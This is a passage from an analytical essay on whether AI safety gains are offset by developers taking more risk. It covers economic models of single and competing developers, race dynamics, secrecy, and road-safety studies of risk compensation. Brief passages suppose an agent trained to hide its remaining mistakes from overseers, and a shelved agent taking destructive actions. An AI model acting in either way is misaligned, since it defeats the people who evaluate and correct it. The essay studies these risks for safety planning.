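P is exactly 0.61 both before the checker exists and after the developer uses it, but this is a coincidence. Whether the checker does harm or good depends on how much it raises S. If it had raised S only to 3, the developer would still have gone to C = 2, and P would have fallen to 0.51 without any spillover. If it had raised S to 8, P would have risen to 0.78 even after the developer went to its ceiling.

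The ceiling matters even more. In the next table, k stays at 1, S rises from 2 to 4, and reuse is assumed always to add 1 to the ceiling. In every row, P is 0.61 before the checker exists.

| Ceiling before reuse | P if only the safety gain reaches the developer | P if engineers also reuse the method | Loss that secrecy can prevent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
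| 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 3 or more | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

With a ceiling of 1, the developer is already building everything it can, so there is no offsetting and spillover causes all the harm. The case for withholding the technique from capabilities teams is therefore strongest here. With a ceiling of 3 or more, secrecy towards outsiders achieves nothing, because the developer could already build more than it wants to risk. Whether MIRI's policy makes sense depends partly on which end of this table real developers are at, and they may move to the other end as their systems improve.

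The formula for survival is also a modeling choice. Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S, which makes small amounts of capability almost harmless. With k at zero, the developer then chooses C so that P is two thirds, whatever S is, so the offsetting is still full. Trammell's post also mentions P = S/(C + S), but under that formula the payoff keeps rising with C whenever S is larger than k. The developer therefore builds nothing when S is below k and as much as it can when S is above k. Above k, further safety work raises survival in full, and only spillover can undo the gain. The general tendency Trammell describes is fairly robust, since better safety usually makes higher capability more attractive, but the sizes of the losses depend on the formula.

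The model also fits poorly when risk is low. A developer with k = 1 and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe must either have barely begun to build anything risky, with S at about 1.02, or be at its ceiling and have done a lot of safety work. If it has barely begun and has a high ceiling, doubling S would lower P from 0.98 to 0.60, which seems far too large a response for a real company. If it is at its ceiling, doubling S would halve the risk to about 1 percent. Two developers that report the same risk can thus respond to the same method in opposite ways, and an outsider can't tell from the risk estimate alone how a company would respond.

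Nobody can measure S directly, either. If the nonprofit and the executives both think the checker raises S to 4 but it really raises it to 3, P ends up at 0.51. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a related model in which safety knowledge reduces hazard, the chance per month of catastrophe given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard H gives a survival chance of e^(−H), so H corresponds to Trammell's C/S, which halves when S doubles. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the hazard of a given model in 2.9 months. But this figure comes from fitting the model to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

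### Developers that don't weigh risk so carefully

Trammell's developer works out the best possible trade between risk and benefit, but real companies may not. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a company with limited willingness to give up usefulness for safety. In one version, employees who care about safety negotiate with management, perhaps by threatening to quit, and management agrees to give up usefulness up to a fixed total.

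Suppose this company always gives up exactly 1 unit of capability for safety. With a ceiling of 2, it chooses C = 1 both before and after it gets the checker, so P rises from 0.61 to 0.78 with no offsetting. If the engineers reuse the checker and raise the ceiling to 3, the company moves to C = 2 and P falls back to 0.61. Secrecy would prevent that entire loss. With a fixed safety budget like this one, withholding techniques from capabilities teams therefore preserves the full gain in P without a cap.

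Probably few companies keep to such a budget when a much safer product would let them enter a new market. The release procedure from the first section also makes keeping to one less likely, because it depends on the estimated risk and not on what the safeguards cost.

Redwood Research considers another possibility, in which a company adopts safety measures to satisfy employees, regulators, outside assessors or the public. It will then choose the measures that please those people at the lowest cost, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Offsetting would depend on what those people believe about the measures. A visible but weak safeguard might free the company to release a stronger agent, while an effective safeguard that nobody outside understood would do little to change the decision, and the company might not install it at all. Under this kind of pressure, the actual value of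 S in the formula for survival can differ greatly from what the people who decide believe it to be.

### Spending a safety gain on an earlier launch

Developers choose when to launch as well as what to build. Bostrom models a single decision-maker who can wait while safety research reduces the risk of a superintelligent system, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He finds that the best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because a brief wait removes most of the danger, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths.

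A simplified version is enough to show what happens to a safety gain. Suppose the world faces a 1 percent yearly chance of some other disaster that would end everything, and the risk from launching starts at 40 percent. Safety research reduces the launch risk, r, by a constant proportion λ each year. Another year of waiting gains about λr and costs about 0.01 × (1 − r), since the other disaster matters only if the launch would have gone well. The best moment comes when these are equal, which is when

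r = 0.01/(0.01 + λ).

If λ is 1 percent, the decision-maker launches immediately at the full 40 percent risk. If λ is 10 percent, it waits about 15 years and launches at a risk of 9 percent. If λ is 100 percent, it waits less than 4 years and launches at a risk of 1 percent.

Now suppose that λ is 10 percent and someone discovers a method that halves the launch risk at once, from 40 to 20 percent. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula for r, so the decision-maker still launches at 9 percent, but seven years earlier. The earlier launch fully offsets the method's effect on launch risk. But people spend seven fewer years exposed to the other disaster, which raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 78 to 84 percent.

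If a discovery instead speeds up later safety research, raising λ from 10 to 20 percent, the decision-maker launches about four years earlier and at a risk of 5 percent rather than 9. Some of the safety gain remains because each year of waiting now achieves more. This may be a reason to favour research that speeds up other safety research over a single finished fix, although tools that speed up one kind of AI research may well speed up others.

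### Safety gains that the developer doesn't know about

In one row of the table of disclosure cases, the developer uses a safety method without its executives knowing. Secrecy would then prevent offsetting, and the full safety gain would remain. Trammell considers raising S secretly but doubts that it is possible. An insight about how to make AI safer presumably has no effect until the developer knows about it and implements it, so S doesn't rise while the insight stays secret.

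That reply is convincing when a nonprofit keeps a result secret. It is somewhat less convincing for a large company, because the person who installs a safeguard there is often not the person who approves the release. A safety team could run the step checker and tell the executives only that it had made some routine improvements.

Even so, the secret would be hard to keep. Once the checker was running, the executives would see the shelved agent stop doing destructive things. A hidden gain is more likely to stay hidden if it concerns a rare failure that nobody has observed, as with a car safety feature the driver doesn't know about. The safety team would also have to understate its results when the company asked for a risk estimate, and argue for money and computing power without saying what they were for. If the executives found out, they would probably discount the team's later warnings,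 including the correct ones.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* raises a similar difficulty. Solving a problem that company leaders can't see shouldn't bring a release forward, but Dai thinks they are unlikely to use the solution while the problem is still obscure to them. The safety work that wouldn't be offset is again work the developer has little reason to adopt. Dai therefore prefers to make obscure problems visible before solving them.

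Partial ignorance is easier to achieve than complete secrecy. Suppose the checker raises S from 2 to 4 but the executives think it has raised S only to 2.5. They choose C = 1.5 and P rises to 0.69, so roughly half of the safety gain remains. Trammell advises people who worry about offsetting to prefer safety work that developers underestimate. An honest researcher can do this by choosing what to work on and not overselling it.

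Overselling does the most damage of any case in the table. If the developer announces the checker and its executives believe in it, but nobody turns it on, P falls from 0.61 to 0.37. The same would happen if the checker ran but didn't work. A commenter on Dai's post worried about a worse case, where work on visible problems makes hidden ones more severe. If a training method removed an agent's obvious mistakes but left it better at hiding the others, the executives might believe S was 4 when it had fallen to 1.5. They would then choose C = 2, and P would be 0.26.

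However, misjudging safety doesn't always strengthen offsetting. Suppose, leaving the ceiling aside, that a developer with k = 1 always believes it has twice as much safety as it has. It takes far too much risk at every stage, with P at 0.22 when S is 2 and 0.17 when S is 4, compared with 0.61 and 0.47 for a developer that judges its safety correctly. But safety work lowers P for both. Offsetting becomes stronger or weaker when a developer misjudges how much each new piece of work helps. If it thinks that doubling S has quadrupled it, it will respond too strongly. If it thinks that quadrupling S has only doubled it, safety work can raise survival even though k is positive.

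This also answers part of an objection raised by a commenter on Trammell's post, who argued that people who build AI and people who try to make it safe mostly want the same things and disagree about the facts. Trammell thought their values differed too, but agreed that the disagreement about facts might matter more. If the disagreement is mainly about facts, better evidence can help without any new safety technique. Suppose S is 2, but the executives believe it is 4 until they learn the true value from an evaluation. They then go from C = 2 back to C = 1, and P rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Withholding that evaluation from the developer would be a serious mistake. Another commenter thought that much of what people call technical safety work already has this effect, because it helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are, which matters especially when there are several developers.

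### Protections outside the developer's control

Some protections work even if the developer installs nothing. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their own software. By June 2026 they had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses, and Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Once an organisation fixes a weakness, attackers can no longer exploit it, whichever company's model they use. Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

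Trammell's reply about secret gains doesn't apply to protections like these. A water company can repair its software without telling any AI developer, and S still rises. If the people deciding on the next release don't count the repair, they have no reason to offset it. This is an exception to the claim that secrecy cannot help with offsetting, though probably a small one. Repairs across thousands of organisations are hard to hide, and in Project Glasswing the developer was running the programme. Anthropic knew that its partners were becoming harder to attack and could take this into account, although it said that a general release would require better safeguards on the model and did not name its partners' repairs as a requirement.

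Openly known protections can also avoid being offset if they help only with systems of roughly the current strength. Suppose a protection raises S to 4 for any system up to C = 1 but leaves it at 2 for anything stronger. The developer's expected payoff is 1.56 if it stays at C = 1 and 1.10 if it goes to C = 2. It therefore stays, and P is 0.78 without secrecy or a cap. Software repairs may be partly like this, because a stronger model will find flaws that the current one missed.

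Trammell recommends looking for safety work that makes a moderately capable system much safer without doing the same for a more capable one that the developer has shelved out of fear. But a developer about to release the moderately capable system has good reasons to do this work itself. Outsiders who do it may only save the developer effort, while the problems of much stronger systems, which fewer people are working on, get less attention.

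## Models of competing developers

### What a rival changes

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, so if it waits for safer methods, it loses only the benefits of its own system in the meantime. A developer with rivals may also lose customers and its lead. Its caution also protects it less, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would be just as bad for it as one it caused itself.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected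 value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work and still move faster. An outside safety method that frees some of a firm's safety staff acts partly like extra resources, so it might reduce risk when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

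### A breakthrough that everyone shares

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) asked whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduced it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

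In the model, a curve gives the best performance each company can reach at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But a company can also trade the added safety for more performance. Suppose two companies each sell an agent with a 10 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, and a new method cuts this to 5 percent. If one company keeps its risk at 5 percent while the other releases a stronger agent at 10 percent, the cautious company loses business. Both therefore release stronger agents with a 10 percent risk, and neither gains on the other.

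Companies can offset safety gains by raising performance only up to what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where higher performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already at this boundary and, like Trammell's developer at its technical ceiling, can't offset a safety gain. Safety research may therefore be most useful when companies are reckless.

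Companies that are already somewhat cautious can become less cautious in response to a safety gain, which may entirely offset the gain if it is small. If the gain is large, they reach a point where they can't reduce their caution any further, and the rest of the gain makes their systems safer.

Trammell's developer, by contrast, usually becomes more dangerous before it reaches its ceiling. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk possible but highly unlikely in practice, because risk would rise only if the safety improvement worked at every level of performance and a particular rule decided who wins the competition. Some protections fail the first condition because they help only with systems of roughly the current strength.

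The model leaves out direct spillover. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety improvement might help researchers push the performance boundary outwards, and that even companies at the boundary would then offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than cautious companies would.

### The dangerous valley

A small safety gain can also do harm when a developer with only one system must decide whether to deploy it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. Even a selfish developer withholds a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would harm the developer too. If the system is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and people are mostly safe. At intermediate levels of alignment, deployment can be good for the developer but bad for everyone else.

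Suppose that deploying a system would bring its developer a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 90 if there is a catastrophe. The developer expects to gain from deploying at any risk below 10 percent. For society as a whole, including the developer, the benefit is 20 and the loss is 1,980, so deployment is worthwhile only at a risk below 1 percent. In the valley between 1 and 10 percent, the developer expects to gain from deployment but society expects to lose. Alignment research that cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent gets the system deployed, with an expected loss to society of 80, while research that cuts it to 0.5 percent produces an expected gain of 10.

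Competition widens the valley because a developer that stays out of the market loses customers to its rival. If that loss would be 10, the developer will deploy at any risk below 20 percent.

Guest and colleagues note that developers may also enter the valley without realising it, because nobody can estimate these risks well. The same problem can arise when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that could be dangerous even before release. Their main remedies bring the developer's risk tolerance closer to society's, for example through licences, or limit how many actors can deploy a dangerous system on their own. One remedy involves keeping a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) secret, rather than safety research, so that reckless people can't steal and run the model.

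They don't think the valley is a reason to give up alignment research, which they expect to be highly beneficial with suitable precautions. They also worry more about direct spillover than about the valley, though they did not attempt a rigorous ranking.

### Pacing along a moving safety threshold

A single breakthrough may matter less than how quickly safety research advances year after year. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The firms can't affect this threshold.

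There is a risk of disaster only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow the further that firm is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the risk straight away, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms consider only their profits, so they ignore any harm to the public.

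Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. Once the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up, then advance alongside it at speed g.

In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant, λ, above the threshold. Two firms that race instead of pacing gain extra capability at a rate of 1 − g, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits. If λ is smaller than this, the risk is worth taking for both firms and they can't sustain pacing. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone,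 unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.4, the speed of safety progress makes all the difference:

| Safety speed g | (1 − g)(α − β) | (1 − g)α | Possible equilibrium when λ = 0.4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced all along. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar situation in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

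Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms gain less from outrunning safety. It also encourages racing by making it less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong under their assumptions. Racing can still be an equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold.

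Firms that pace along the threshold turn all safety progress into speed. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they develop at 0.9 instead of 0.5 and gain no extra safety margin. If a breakthrough lifts the threshold, they race until they have used up the gain. This is full offsetting as defined in the first section, but it does no harm in the model because the risk is zero before and after.

That conclusion holds only if there is a level of capability below which there is no danger, and firms know where that threshold is. Suppose they set it slightly too high and so face a 1 percent chance of disaster every year. Over ten years, the chance of a disaster is almost 10 percent. Faster safety research would let them reach greater capability in those ten years but wouldn't lower the yearly risk, because they would keep raising capability as the threshold rose. The obscure safety problems Wei Dai describes,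 which company leaders fail to notice, are the kind that would lead firms to misjudge the threshold.

A safety breakthrough can also lead firms to pause, which is the opposite of offsetting. Firms far above the threshold may race even when a pacing equilibrium exists, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. If a breakthrough brings the threshold close enough, they pause. A smaller breakthrough might leave them racing, though at less risk if the hazard depends on how far above the threshold they are.

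### How much racing developers give back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three developers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake, while finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

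When the three developers race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the single research share that maximises their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

These results describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent.

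The two speeds differ because a racing developer requires a larger safety gain before it accepts a month's delay. Gan measures safety by the total hazard H, where the chance of survival is e^(−H). Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, which makes up for getting the benefits later. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so this threshold triples to 0.0075. The risk of losing the prize adds another 0.075. A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers H by about 0.083, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

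Gan then raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers, whose payments the model does not include. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule, with the same 25 percent for safety, it is 4.1 percent. Most of that difference comes from the slower pace under the rule, which brings the risk below 6 percent even when safety gets only 5 percent of computing power.

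More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of safety research yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent with capability research unchanged. But the developers speed up capability research in response, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, this speeding up offset between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

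Gan's developers keep most of a safety gain, whereas those in the safety-performance tradeoff model may keep none. The likely reason is that Gan's developers are already close to their top speed, so they can't trade much of the extra safety for speed. Even if they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff period would shrink only from 18 months to 14.6.

The common rule is also close to a pause, since it reduces capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47 percent. That is still lower than racing developers achieve by spending five times as much on safety.

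One developer's restraint accomplishes much less. If it alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible promise to go slowly can lead competitors to slow down, but in Gan's model, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what the developers would have anyway. Gan also expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

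### Secrecy about progress

Competitors can hide their progress without hiding their safety methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when competing teams know each other's progress. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

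Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability. It is safer for each team to know only its own capability than for both teams to know both, except in the last row, where there is less enmity and a narrower range of capability. When both capabilities are known, the teams may find that they are nearly level, and the leader then has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks mainly if that capability is low, and such a team seldom wins if capability varies widely.

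Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the case for secrecy depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, so a small lead improves a competitor's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. Openness still leads close rivals to cut corners, but competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, this reduction in competition outweighs the corner-cutting, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety partly because the US government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

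In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, and secrecy makes restraint harder for them. If a firm can hide its internal models for a year and the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed, the firm could build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms therefore keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the delay. Firms pace regardless of the delay if the hazard is high enough, and never pace if it is low enough.

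Openness can make outcomes worse even when firms can react. *Racing to Ruin* covers firms that can stop only once, permanently. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But when a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, somewhat faster news can make matters worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. Still, for developers who watch each other for years, the case for openness about progress seems stronger than Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest. They themselves noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

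### Secrecy about methods

Gan finds that sharing capability findings, which seems the kind of openness most likely to cause direct spillover, could remove the race. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so developers would gain nothing by moving faster. Each developer's work would also advance everyone's systems, so the developer would have to count all the danger it added instead of a third. The developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

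Real publication is unlikely to work this well. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, and one that holds back some of its research has a private reason to hurry. Foreign competitors can read the findings without sharing their own. A leader could instead make sharing conditional. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse pacts in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

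None of these results show what happens when researchers withhold a safety method. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a method withheld from both firms can't raise the safety threshold. Pacing firms would develop more slowly but be no safer, because their risk was already zero. Racing firms would stay further above the threshold, and slower safety progress would give them more reason to keep racing. In Gan's scenario, withholding the discovery that makes safety research 25 percent more productive would leave the risk at 75 percent. Sharing it would lower the risk to 66 percent, even though developers would use part of the gain to speed up.

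Guest and colleagues recommend a narrower kind of withholding, in which some findings that could also improve capabilities are shared only with groups working to reduce AI risks. They think this will often be inappropriate, because outsiders would find it harder to check the findings or build on them. It could limit direct spillover, but could not limit offsetting if those groups include a developer's safety team.

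The effect of a safety method also depends on which developer receives it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two bitter rivals (e = 1) know each other's capabilities, the one behind takes no precautions and the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A new method that halves the performance lost for each unit of safety would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.6, reducing the chance of disaster to 40 percent, whether or not its rival also has the method. If only the rival has it, the chance stays at 70 percent, because the rival takes no precautions and so gains no performance from the method.

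No offsetting occurs in that example because the teams' capabilities are fixed and a winning team gains nothing from a higher score. If the leader could use the method to build something more valuable, as in the safety-performance tradeoff model, it might not stay at a safety level of 0.6.

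## Studies of people and organisations that became safer

The models with one developer and with several allow anything from no offsetting to more than full offsetting, so they don't determine how much to expect. Researchers have measured similar responses elsewhere, mostly on roads. Banks and aviation authorities are more comparable to an AI company than drivers are, because they write down how much risk they will accept and few drivers do.

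### Drivers in safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens and dual brake systems. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He found no benefit, as he recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016). Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt better protected drove more recklessly.

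Other researchers disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in data collected over many years, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

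National totals are hard to interpret, partly because drivers choose their cars. If careful people are the first to buy cars with a new safety feature, the feature will seem to prevent crashes they would have avoided anyway. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to correct for this by studying 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. Careful drivers were more likely to have these features. After allowing for that, Winston and colleagues found no significant effect of either feature on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

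That inference is less certain than it seems. Winston and colleagues had no data on how fast anyone drove, and only 16 of the 646 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, which is too few to detect a moderate benefit. Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so drivers who offset this protection by driving faster should have had more collisions, but there was no significant increase.

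Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, offers a simple way to compare such studies. Let ΔS_eng be the safety improvement that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour, and ΔS_act the improvement that actually follows. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) ΔS_eng

where f measures how people respond. At f = 0 there is no offsetting, at −0.5 people offset half the gain, at −1 the offsetting is full, and below −1 it is more than full.

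Evans found examples across this whole range. For laws that make people wear seat belts, he put f between −0.1 and 0.2, so there was almost no offsetting. In an experiment on closed roads, drivers offset most of a safety gain. They waited in a stationary car and chose the last moment they would cross in front of an approaching car. Giving the waiting car its full acceleration added 0.50 seconds to its safety margin, but drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which makes f about −0.74.

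The best road evidence on antilock brakes comes from Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them, so differences between careful and reckless buyers could not distort the result. An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Taxis with the brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change. Their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice. But the extra crashes were less serious than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans thinks the brakes reduced harm, though by less than engineers expected. He gives no crash counts, so it is hard to tell how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

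Some of the missing benefit of antilock brakes may be due to drivers not knowing how to use them, rather than to recklessness. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research organisation, drivers who knew more about the brakes reported fewer accidents.

### Racing drivers

Racetracks remove many of these difficulties because the same drivers return to the same tracks in similar cars. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they found that reckless driving increased by about 2 percent when cars became 10 percent safer between 1972 and 1993. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so the increase did not come only from newcomers.

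If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, a 10 percent improvement would reduce them by 8.2 percent (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918), which makes f about −0.18. NASCAR drivers crashed more often but were injured less.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is full offsetting. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) found that one NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews in more danger. Some of the people endangered by the drivers' response were therefore not the people the rule protected, as with the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. Many of the people who would suffer from an AI company's mistakes are in the same position as those spectators.

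Evans doubts that we can learn much about ordinary driving from racing. Drivers in the Indianapolis 500 have died at about 1,400 times the normal rate per mile, and they gain enormously from going slightly faster, whereas most commuters gain little from arriving three minutes early. AI developers seem closer to racing drivers in this respect, because they have rivals, earn more by moving faster, and employ people to think about the risk. But the estimated offset in racing ranges from about a fifth of a safety gain to all of it, so these studies don't provide a figure that could be applied to AI.

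### Gains that people don't notice

James Hedlund, an injury-prevention researcher, reviewed this literature in a 2000 lecture and set out when compensation is likely. People have to know about a safety measure, and it has to affect them. They also need something to gain from changing their behaviour and enough freedom to change it.

An AI company that has installed a good safeguard usually meets all of these conditions. Hiding the safeguard from the company would remove the first condition, and limiting what the company may release would remove the last.

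The road evidence fits the idea that ignorance prevents offsetting. Evans found no case in which drivers responded measurably to a safety change they couldn't see. His example is the steel beams inside car doors. Most drivers don't know whether their car has them, so f should be very close to zero. This is weaker support than a direct comparison would be, because a small response to a hidden feature would be very hard to detect. It still makes Peltzman's finding of complete offsetting harder to explain, because drivers could not see several of the features he studied, such as the energy-absorbing steering column. To cancel the whole benefit, they would have had to overreact to the visible features or respond to a general belief that new cars were safer.

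People who know they are safer often don't take more risks. Evans found almost no change in how people drove after seat belt laws, even though drivers can hardly fail to notice a belt. He argues that people respond much more to how likely a crash seems than to how bad it would be. Drivers feel the effect of better brakes and tyres on every journey, but a belt matters only in a crash, which most drivers never expect. (Formula One drivers, who do expect to crash, responded more strongly to changes in their chance of surviving one.) If AI executives think like ordinary drivers, they will respond most to safeguards that stop frequent, visible failures, such as the step checker.

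People can also respond to a safety gain that doesn't exist, as they might if a developer announced the step checker but never switched it on. A five-year American study compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 people at the painted crossings and 31 at the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while drivers took no more care.

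The reverse happened in Sweden in 1967, when the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Car insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed, although people had expected more crashes. Road deaths were back at their old level after two years. Drivers probably took more care while the change felt dangerous.

### Hidden and known protection in medical trials

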